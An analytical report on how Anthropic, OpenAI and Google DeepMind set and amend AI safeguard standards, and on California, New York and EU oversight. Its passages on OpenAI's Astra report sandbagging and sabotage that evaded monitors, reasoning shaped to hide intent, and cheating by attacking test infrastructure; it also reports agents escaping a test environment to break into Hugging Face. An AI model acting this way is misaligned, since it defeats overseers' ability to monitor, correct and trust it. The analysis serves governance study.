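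OpenAI still has not published a Critical standard for the other two areas, biology and self-improvement. It has begun preparing one for biology by developing four scenarios, consulting 25 specialists at a two-day workshop and extending its list of possible safeguards. It judged that Astra was below Critical in biology and below even High in self-improvement. The promise to halt therefore still applies in both areas, and OpenAI has more time to write these standards than it had in August.

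### Were Astra's safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI's leadership decided that they were, on the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group. The public evidence is stronger for misuse than for misalignment.

On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The comparison favors Astra because automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. The test covered only the model's own refusals, but the released version also has classifiers and account monitoring. Four outside companies tested the whole system with more information than an ordinary user would have, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and says it has added protections against them.

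Access restrictions reduce the risk further. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a working attack that demonstrates a flaw. It completed 92 percent for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on verifying these users' identities and on the security of their accounts.

OpenAI built a misalignment test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a model may behave better because it recognises a test, and to add that finding no failures does not prove a model reliable.

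Monitoring is supposed to catch what alignment training misses, but the results were worse for Astra than for the previous model. Astra is better at controlling the reasoning that the monitors read and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI had seen this behaviour mainly when it asked for it. Still, OpenAI released a model at its highest capability level while one of the main safeguards for that level was becoming less dependable. The framework allowed this because it sets no minimum for how well monitoring has to work.

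### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind defined capability thresholds, which it called Critical Capability Levels, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It separately described generic levels of security mitigations and of deployment mitigations. The security levels started at ordinary company practice and rose past strict limits on any one employee's access to the weights. But DeepMind did not assign a mitigation level to each threshold, so outsiders could not tell which of these mitigations a particular model would require.

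In February 2025, DeepMind recommended a RAND security level for each capability threshold: SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Its standards for AI research were more specific than Anthropic's or OpenAI's at the time. Anthropic required "at least" ASL-4 for its top research threshold but had not defined ASL-4, and OpenAI had no standard for its Critical threshold.

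For weapons, however, DeepMind asked for less security than Anthropic did. RAND's scale covers criminal syndicates and insiders only from SL3 up. DeepMind's recommendation was below that level, so the company could have followed it without protecting the weights from any of its own employees. Google's security may well be better, since the company has defended itself against state hackers for many years, but the framework does not require it to be.

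For deployment, DeepMind replaced the ladder with a safety argument. Staff develop safeguards, argue that these have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and submit the argument to an internal governance body before general release. In September 2025 DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced research thresholds. That extension addresses the same danger as OpenAI's disputed requirement for High cyber models, but DeepMind tied it to a model's AI research capability instead of its hacking capability.

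DeepMind's security levels are recommendations, which makes them much weaker than requirements. DeepMind presented them as advice to the whole industry, arguing that one careful company cannot protect society if others leave similar models unprotected. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. If a model crosses a threshold without the recommended security in place, DeepMind has departed from its own advice but has not clearly broken a promise. Anthropic took much the same approach a year later, when it turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations.

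DeepMind sets an alert threshold somewhat below each capability threshold so that it can act on test results before a model reaches the capability threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the capability threshold, and responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the alert threshold for help with weapons. DeepMind released it with extra protections against misuse while continuing to investigate.

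An alert gives DeepMind a reason to start building safeguards early, which OpenAI lacked when Astra's results arrived. But an alert requires only a response plan, whose contents DeepMind decides, rather than a fixed set of protections. The two alerts in 2025 did not test whether DeepMind would follow its recommended security levels, because it did not conclude in either case that the model had crossed the threshold.

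The three companies specified their safeguards in different forms and with different amounts of time to spare.

| Developer and level | Form of requirement | Specified | First applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Mainly a control list, then mainly outcome standards | September 2023; rewritten October 2024; insider rule narrowed May 2025 | May 2025 |
| OpenAI, High | Control list for security; safety argument for misuse and misalignment | April 2025 | July 2025 (biology); February 2026 (cybersecurity) |
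| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity only) | Broad outcomes with some specific controls, outside the framework | August to September 2026 | August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended RAND levels for security; safety argument for deployment | May 2024 (generic levels); February 2025 (by threshold) | August 2025 (precautions against misuse after an alert) |

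## Who can change a safeguard standard, and what must be disclosed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each change their safeguard standards without outside permission. Anthropic has the most detailed procedure. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company then publishes the new text and records the differences in a changelog.

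In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish each revision before it took effect. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has only had to publish a revision by the day it takes effect. Neither version sets a notice period or provides for outside comment, so the public may not learn of a weaker standard until it already applies.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, a company employee, proposes amendments, decides what unclear passages mean, oversees compliance and, with the chief executive, judges whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. The board is therefore the only body in the procedure that can stop an amendment that the officer and the chief executive want.

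### What the Trust can do

The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company consults them on amendments but doesn't need their consent. The Trust gained other powers in 2026. Under version 3.0, the Trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. Version 3.2 gave the Trust a say over outside reviews and a right to regular briefings.

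None of these powers lets the Trust block a change to the policy. Its main leverage is over the board. According to Anthropic (2026), it can elect directors and will in time appoint a majority. That has taken longer than planned. Obsolete noted in May 2025 that the Trust had been due to choose three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in total.

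The amendment procedure also covers less than it used to, because much of the detail has moved out of the policy. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can change the details of its ASL-3 protections and report the changes in its Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve those reports, while the board and the Trust normally only receive them. Anthropic can also revise its Roadmap goals without amending the policy.

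Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and to periodically publish information about internal reports of possible non-compliance. Version 3.4 drops both commitments. Under it, the board gets quarterly updates on such reports, and the company "may" tell the public about a substantiated one that involves a material safety risk. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report without redactions, so a fairly large group can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

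### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, amendments go through the same process as decisions about individual models. The people who judge whether safeguards are sufficient therefore also decide what the framework requires, though the board can overrule them. There is no separate body like the Trust to consult. OpenAI also bypassed this process for its Critical cybersecurity safeguards by setting them out in announcements without amending the framework.

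Google DeepMind committed in its September 2025 framework to reviewing the document at least once a year. The framework identifies which internal bodies review a safety argument for a model, but gives much less detail about who approves changes to the framework itself.

### When a competitor goes ahead without safeguards

Each company has also reserved some freedom to do less if its rivals do less. The terms differ a good deal.

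| Policy | When it applies | What the company may do | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A rival has crossed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own models; it must also press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 onwards | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by what others are doing | Go ahead | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how much this influenced the decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and promote regulation |
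| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released or developed a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards, if this does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and they remain more protective than the rival's | The adjustment itself, and information to support the claim that it is still more protective |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decline to follow its own recommendations | Nothing specific to this case, though it aims to inform governments of a serious unmitigated risk |

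OpenAI set itself the strictest conditions. It has to confirm that the rival's model exists, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast under version 2.2. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards better than the rival's, while Anthropic set no minimum. But to show that its safeguards were better, OpenAI would have to know a lot about another company's private defences. DeepMind needs no trigger because its security levels were only recommendations.

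No company has announced that it lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. Anthropic came closest when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It argued that pausing alone could put careless developers in the lead, which is similar to the reasoning in the old clause. But Anthropic wrote in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in the July version.

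Karnofsky cited the old clause when he defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Critics who remembered the policy as unconditional had overlooked this. But the clause allowed lower safeguards only once a rival had become dangerous or was about to. Anthropic instead used the ordinary amendment procedure, which has no such condition.

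A clause of this kind can therefore do little to restrain a company that is free to amend the whole policy. It would matter more if ordinary amendments were harder to make, for instance if they required the Trust's consent. Anthropic currently needs that consent before it can rely heavily on its rivals' behaviour in a Risk Report, but it can rewrite the standard used to assess its safeguards in that report without it.

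The later versions also contain promises that could strengthen safeguards. Anthropic must delay its work in two situations. In a third, where a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must make "a significant effort" to match it but need not delay anything in the meantime.

### What California's law adds

GovAI points out that voluntary policies like these were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

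Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", comply with it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". Every framework must therefore address insiders, but the law doesn't specify which insiders a company has to stop, or how well.

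If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, the law requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need anyone's approval and may publish both after the change takes effect. Anthropic's voluntary procedure is stricter on timing, because it requires publication by the effective date. The law does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification.

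The law is stricter about honesty and compliance. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it is following its framework. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law defines as large. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

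Two other provisions make violations easier to discover. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them. An engineer who only trains models might not be protected.

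### Two documents at Anthropic

A company must comply with the framework it publishes under the law. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said the new framework would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which are not among the thresholds in the current Responsible Scaling Policy.

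Anthropic can therefore break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without being penalized under SB 53 for breaching its framework, unless its compliance framework contains the same promise. The law requires a company to publish and follow "a" framework, and Anthropic has made clear that it means the compliance framework, even though the policy arguably also fits the law's broad definition of a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

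The rule against false statements is broader and covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report to have a protection it knew it lacked, the Attorney General could sue even if the compliance framework never mentioned that protection.

When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". That fairly describes the law's effect on the compliance framework. But eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced most of its voluntary policy, and SB 53 did not require it to disclose that change. Anthropic chose to do so.

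A company may have reasons other than evading the law for keeping two documents. If it faces penalties for breaking its framework, it has a reason to promise only what it is sure it can deliver, and a separate voluntary policy lets it set more ambitious aims. But the most ambitious safeguards are then likely to be unenforceable.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)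 explains that it closely follows California's law in many respects. Both laws concern the frameworks that developers publish.

The most important difference for safeguard standards may be the regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. A regulator with that power could specify what a framework has to contain, or what counts as an adequate explanation for a change, without waiting for the legislature, though how far the office will go is unknown.

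The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code. Its safety and security chapter applies to a framework that each signatory writes, and Anthropic's compliance framework appears to fill this role. In July 2026 Anthropic listed harmful manipulation among the risks its framework covers. The Code requires signatories to consider that risk, but Anthropic had not mentioned it when introducing the framework seven months earlier.

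Under the Code, every new version of a company's framework needs a changelog explaining how and why it changed. The company must give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Regulators therefore learn of a change sooner and in more detail than under California's law, but the public may learn less.

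The Code also regulates the content of safeguards more closely than SB 53. Signatories must define a security goal that names the attackers their defences are meant to stop, including insiders. They must also base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) presents this requirement alongside the companies' own policies.

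### If Anthropic narrowed the insider rule today

Suppose Anthropic had kept its March 2025 rule on insiders and now, in December 2026, wanted to exclude employees with access to the weights. Where the rule was written would determine what Anthropic had to disclose.

| Where the rule is | Who decides | What Anthropic must disclose | Could anyone else refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | New text and changelog, to the public, by the effective date | No |
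| Risk Report | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Noteworthy changes, to the public, generally in the next report (due every three to six months) | No |
| Compliance framework, under SB 53 | Anthropic | New text and justification, to the public, within 30 days if the change is material | No; the Attorney General can sue over a violation |
| Compliance framework, under the EU Code | Anthropic | Changelog and unredacted text, to the AI Office, within five business days | Not in advance; the European Commission can intervene afterwards |

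The second row is closest to Anthropic's present arrangements. Version 3.4 of the policy no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop, and the company has described the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in its Risk Reports. Anthropic could therefore make a change like the one in May 2025 today without a board vote. It would still have to keep its actual protections as strong as before, but that requirement would not prevent such a change, because the May 2025 change altered what Anthropic promised and not necessarily what it did.

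Anthropic called the change minor in 2025, and under SB 53 it might argue that the amendment was not material. That argument would be weak if the new wording excluded much of the technical staff, but a court would rule on it only if the Attorney General brought a case.

Even if the change was material, SB 53 would have required little beyond what Anthropic did voluntarily in 2025. The company published the new text at once, and the changelog contained a justification. If the law had been in force then, it would have let Anthropic wait until 13 June, about three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4, to explain the amendment.

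The law would have mattered more in the weeks before 14 May. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic was already violating the stricter rule by then. If that rule had been in a framework covered by SB 53, a violation would have been unlawful, and amending the text afterwards would not have changed that. The law would also have protected an employee working on these risks who reported the violation to the Attorney General. Anthropic could still have cited interim measures or a narrower reading of the rule in its defence.

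The European Commission has the strongest powers of any of these authorities, although it does not approve frameworks in advance. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand that a developer reduce a serious risk, to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and to fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore make a weakened safeguard very costly to keep, but it would probably need to show that the model was insufficiently protected, not just that the company had once promised more.

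### Enforcement so far

SB 53's duty to comply was in dispute within weeks of taking effect. In a February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by not following its own framework. OpenAI responded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. This defence illustrates a difficulty in enforcing such a duty, because the state must prove what a company promised, in text the company wrote, before it can prove that the company broke the promise. No public enforcement action is known to have followed.

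California's larger case concerns the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, accuses OpenAI of developing advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

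The allegation most relevant to promised safeguards is that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment, and by its own account learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

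The complaint's caption cites two older and broader laws, one against unfair business practices and one on public nuisance. The first covers deceptive and unlawful conduct in general, so the state does not have to rely on the exact wording of a company's safety framework and can also use the company's other statements about its safeguards.

SB 53 provides for a fine when a developer breaks its framework, but here the state is also asking for an injunction. If it wins, a judge could order OpenAI to adopt particular protections, and OpenAI could not remove that obligation by amending its own policy.

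## Can safeguard standards be fixed in advance?

California, New York and the European Union let AI developers rewrite their safeguards if they disclose the change. Under a stricter approach, a developer would set its safeguards well before any model needs them and not change them afterwards. Whether that is wise depends on how well anyone can predict what a more capable model will require, and on how much outsiders can trust the developer to decide later.

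### The case for deciding early

A developer has the most reason to lower a requirement just before a release. In the last few weeks, a weaker standard may prevent the delay of a launch that customers and investors expect, and the people who decide whether the requirement is too strict would also be hurt by a delay. Anthropic's change to its insider rule eight days before a release is the obvious example, whether or not the change was justified. A company that decides a year earlier may also be biased, but it has less at stake, because a weaker standard would only save it some future work.

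Staff also need to know what they are working towards. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 of its policy that work on safeguards may require sacrifices from several parts of the company and conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". If the target is public, the people responsible for a safeguard can cite it when colleagues want them to work on a product instead.

Outsiders can compare an early standard with what the company later does, so they can see if it misses the standard or changes the text. GovAI argues that a pause under Anthropic's old policy would have credibly signaled danger, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable and still justifies a release would not cause the same reaction. Competitors also pay attention to these changes. GovAI counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks by early 2026, many modelled on Anthropic's, and worried that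 some would use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

### The case against

Holden Karnofsky, who led that rewrite, set out the opposing argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A rigid commitment makes it "harder to do the wrong thing" later if the company anticipated the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't. A company should therefore be more reluctant to make a commitment when it is less sure that the commitment will still make sense.

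Ideas about the threat can change. When Karnofsky and METR designed if-then commitments, they imagined that a model would at some point become recognisably dangerous. Anthropic instead activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after much work, including a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects it to last a long time. A rule that requires a pause as soon as a model enters the grey zone could stop a company for years over a danger it cannot demonstrate to anyone else.

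The best safeguards may also not exist yet when the company writes its list. In 2023, Anthropic could hardly have named the particular classifiers it relied on two years later.

Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general. Karnofsky considers ASL-3 a partial success but suspects that even it skewed Anthropic's priorities. He worries that the standard's focus on model weights led the company to neglect "unsexy" improvements that would have helped against many more kinds of attack.

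### How each side answers the other

Supporters of early standards can reply that a commitment need not be permanent. Karnofsky wants good policies to withstand badly motivated changes without making every change difficult. But someone has to judge which changes are well motivated, and at Anthropic the executives who propose a change have a large say in that judgment.

Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, noting that he spent about a year getting the 2026 rewrite adopted. But the company replaced its March 2025 insider rule after six weeks, in a footnote that lowered the standard for an imminent release. The footnote apparently met much less internal resistance than the rewrite, which Anthropic announced and defended at length. If amendments are to be difficult, the difficulty should apply mainly to changes like the footnote.

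Opponents such as Karnofsky reply to the argument about incentives that rigid commitments mostly constrain companies that take safety seriously, because a company that made a commitment for show will drop it once it becomes burdensome. The serious companies then suffer most from any mistakes in the commitments. This is probably right about companies at either extreme, but a large company employs people with different priorities, and a written requirement helps those who care about safety win arguments with those who don't. Karnofsky's own account of how the classifiers got built describes much the same thing.

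Opponents also hope that a duty to explain changes can achieve much of what a duty to comply would. Karnofsky recalls that when Anthropic's staff considered changing the classifiers or exempting a customer, someone would often point out that they would have to justify it in the next update of the company's safeguards report. He liked this because it discouraged risky changes without forbidding them. But it worked because the report described particular safeguards in detail. If Anthropic had written only that the risk was acceptable, staff would have had no change to explain. Even the more flexible approach therefore needs to start from a detailed description of the safeguards.

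### When it pays to write the rule first

Lawmakers face the same choice. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished laws by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set out. A requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is what Kaplow calls a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, call such open requirements principles, a word that avoids confusion with security and deployment standards. Anthropic's 2023 control list consisted largely of rules, though some were very loose. Its later outcome standards and safety arguments are closer to principles.

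Kaplow argued that rules usually take more work to write, while principles take more work to interpret, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to behave as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. Kaplow treated the amount of detail as a separate matter. A company can decide early and still keep the rule simple, for example by requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights.

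A rule has to be drafted only once, whereas somebody has to interpret a principle each time it applies. Early specification is therefore more useful for questions that come up often. Engineers ask for access to model weights all the time, and debating each request from first principles would waste time. A company decides only once whether to release its first model that can automate AI research, so detailed rules written years earlier might never apply in the form their drafters expected.

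There are two other reasons to set safeguard rules early, unless the information needed to write a good rule will arrive only later. Some protections take years to build. And if only the developer knows how much a safeguard would cost, it can exaggerate the cost to avoid the requirement.

Schuett and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to nine safety practices that the UK government had listed in 2023. For each, they asked how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies' interests match the public's. These are some of their answers for the near future:

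| Practice | How specific | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security controls | In the middle | Much depends on technical details, but experts have already drafted fairly prescriptive guidance |
| Preventing misuse | Abstract | The best techniques are likely to change |
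| Responsible scaling policies | Abstract | Experts disagree widely about which safeguards suit which capabilities |

For misuse, they suggested that a standards body might set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, and leave the method to the company. In 2024 they noted research suggesting that work on a model's internal representations might prove more effective than the usual training to refuse. This was a good forecast, since by 2026 Anthropic's main classifier system used a detector that reads a model's internal signals.

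Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and adding rules as good practice emerges. Anthropic likewise hopes its recommendations to the industry will become more specific over time, but its own policy has so far moved the other way, from a list of controls to outcome standards and then to safety arguments. US nuclear regulators also moved in this direction. They began with detailed rules and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and seemed too burdensome. But the regulators had decades of experience with their rules, whereas Anthropic replaced most of its list before having to apply it to a model.

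Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on the US biosafety levels, which set detailed rules for how a laboratory must contain dangerous organisms, down to where it puts the hand-washing sinks. Biologists could be that specific because they had long experience handling such organisms.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues want regulators to enforce the principles, with access to company information, the power to correct bad practice, and perhaps staff in the developers' offices. They reason that it is much easier to judge whether a safeguard is adequate than to specify one. Their argument is not a defence of vague company policies, because under a voluntary policy the company judges its own safeguards.

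They are unsure whether companies' conflicting interests favour rules or principles, since a company might abuse the freedom of a principle or look for loopholes in a rule. But they also say that where interests diverge a lot, a regulator should often either prescribe specific behaviour or closely supervise how companies apply the principles. Without outside supervision, only prescription is left, so their reasoning supports more specific rules in a company's own policy than in a law enforced by a capable regulator.

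### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose releasing a dangerous model with no added protection causes a loss of 100. A rule that turns out to be wrong causes a loss of 30, because it wastes effort and leaves gaps but still provides some protection. A developer that abuses its discretion and sets its safeguard standard too low causes a loss of 50.

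Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the rule will fit badly, causing a loss of 30, and a 30 percent chance that the developer would abuse its discretion, causing a loss of 50. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 30 = 12 under the rule and 0.3 × 50 = 15 under discretion, so the rule is slightly better.

| Situation | Chance the rule fits badly | Chance of abuse | Loss under the rule | Loss under discretion |
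|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 40% | 30% | 12 | 15 |
| Familiar safeguards, such as access controls | 20% | 30% | 6 | 15 |
| Safeguards nobody has yet developed | 70% | 30% | 21 | 15 |
| A regulator supervises the developer closely | 40% | 10% | 12 | 5 |

With the other numbers unchanged, discretion becomes better if the chance of a bad fit rises above 50 percent or the chance of abuse falls below 24 percent. Karnofsky's argument is mainly about the chance of a bad fit, while critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz are talking about abuse, so they could accept each other's points and still disagree about whether discretion is better.

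The size of the losses matters too. If a badly fitting rule forces a careful company to stop for years while others continue, the loss may be much greater than 30. At the starting probabilities, discretion is better once that loss exceeds 37.5. A rule about who may copy the weights is therefore easier to defend than one that halts all training, even if both are equally likely to be wrong.

The assumption that varies most between safeguards is the chance that a standard set early will fit badly. That chance is low for ordinary security controls at the next capability threshold, so a company could reasonably fix those in advance. It is much higher for methods of controlling models several generations ahead, which the same policy could reasonably leave open.

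### Ignorance, cost and bad wording

Companies often explain a change to a safeguard standard by saying that nobody can specify safeguards so early. This is sometimes true, but a standard can also fail because the developer knows what to do and finds it too expensive, or because its wording doesn't match what the developer meant.

| Problem | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the right safeguard | Proving that a very capable model has no dangerous goals | Research, and a requirement that states the aim but not the method |
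| The developer knows it but finds it too costly | Protecting weights against state attackers | More time or money, a requirement on all developers, or an open admission |
| The text is badly worded | Anthropic's undefined "insider"; OpenAI's disputed condition about long-range autonomy | Definitions, worked examples, and outside readers before adoption |

A remedy for one of these problems often won't work for another. More flexible wording won't make a costly safeguard cheaper, though it may hide the company's failure to install that safeguard. Research won't settle whether a cloud company's technician counts as an insider.

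When Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards for its highest thresholds, it cited both uncertainty about what would be needed and the burden of acting alone. Nobody could write a reliable list of controls today for the risk that a model has dangerous goals. Anthropic warns that by the time AI can automate research, AI systems may have produced much of the evidence about their own safety, and may have manipulated it. For model theft, Anthropic knew enough to name an approximate RAND security level, so the obstacle was mostly the burden of acting alone.

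All three problems may have contributed to the May 2025 amendment. Anthropic's public explanation was, in effect, that it had chosen the wrong safeguard, Karnofsky's later account points to cost, and the old footnote conflicted with the main text. A changelog would be more informative if it stated which of these problems each amendment was meant to solve.

### Designs between a fixed rule and a free hand

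An outcome standard that names the attackers to be stopped is less likely to be a bad fit, because the list of people who might steal a model changes more slowly than the technology for stopping them. It doesn't address cost, and a small edit to the list can weaken it a lot, as happened in May 2025. To make such edits easier to notice, a company could publish roughly how many people each exclusion covers and hire testers to play the attackers still on the list.

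Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3. A floor that a company already meets is very unlikely to prove unachievable, but it leads to little new work and protects less as models improve. Its main value may be political. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so a practice that companies already maintain is easier to turn into law.

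**Strengthening only.** A policy could allow the company to raise its standards but never to lower them. This would prevent abuse, but the company could never correct a standard it had set too high. A change can also weaken one protection while strengthening another, which makes it hard to say whether standards have been lowered. Anthropic made such a change when it improved its classifiers and gave less priority to monitoring conversations after they took place.

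A rule that allowed companies only to strengthen their commitments would also discourage ambitious ones, because companies would promise only what they were certain to deliver. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had viewed later revisions as critics now do. Before adding a goal to its Roadmap, Anthropic asked what circumstances might make it regret the commitment. This is a sensible precaution, but under a strengthening-only rule it would exclude almost any difficult goal.

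**Outside approval of reductions.** If an independent reviewer had to approve each reduction, a company could correct mistakes without being free to abuse the power. In the invented example, suppose the reviewer accepts three-quarters of the justified changes and a quarter of the unjustified ones. A quarter of the loss from bad rules remains (3), as does a quarter of the loss from abuse (3.75). The total is 6.75, compared with 12 under a fixed rule and 15 under discretion. But the reviewer has to be good at distinguishing justified changes from unjustified ones. A reviewer who accepts half of each produces a loss of 13.5, which is worse than never allowing a change.

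Good reviewers may be hard to find. Karnofsky said Anthropic was cautious about outside review of its Risk Reports because the reviewer sees very sensitive information, and the company has little recourse if the reviewer is unreasonable. Many Anthropic employees also have friends in the AI safety community and may donate to the non-profits that could do the work. These are fair concerns, but approving an amendment is a smaller task than reviewing a full report. METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust already reads the policy and advises on changes. Anthropic could require the Trust's consent to reductions without creating a new institution.

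### Testing a 90-day freeze

A company could also promise not to lower a standard shortly before it first applies. It could still lower the standard earlier, but not when it has the most to gain from doing so. Karnofsky might accept part of this reasoning, since he defended the timing of the 2026 rewrite partly by arguing that a last-minute change would have sent a much worse signal to other companies than a considered revision made earlier.

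Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, so a 90-day freeze on policy amendments before activation would have begun on 21 February. Anthropic amended its policy 219, 52 and 8 days before activation, and the last two of these amendments fell within the 90 days.

| Amendment | Days before activation | Effect of a freeze on all amendments | Effect of a freeze on reductions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | 219 | Allowed | Allowed |
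| 31 March 2025 | 52 | Blocked | New thresholds allowed; withdrawal of the promise to define the next level early blocked |
| 14 May 2025 | 8 | Blocked | Blocked |

The October amendment contained the largest changes to ASL-3, and a freeze would not have prevented any of them. Anthropic would still have replaced most of its control list, relaxed the testing requirements and dropped its protection against states that target the company. It would also still have loosened the conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. As GovAI points out, the 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A company can still lower its standards before a freeze begins, but critics then have time to respond, in this case seven months.

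In March, a freeze on all amendments would have done some harm by blocking the new CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds. A freeze only on reductions would have let Anthropic add these thresholds but kept its promise to prepare for the level after ASL-3 in place. The company would then have had to define at least the ASL-4 capabilities and warning tests by 22 May or openly break the promise. A freeze on only the ASL-3 safeguards would have blocked nothing in March, because Anthropic did not change them.

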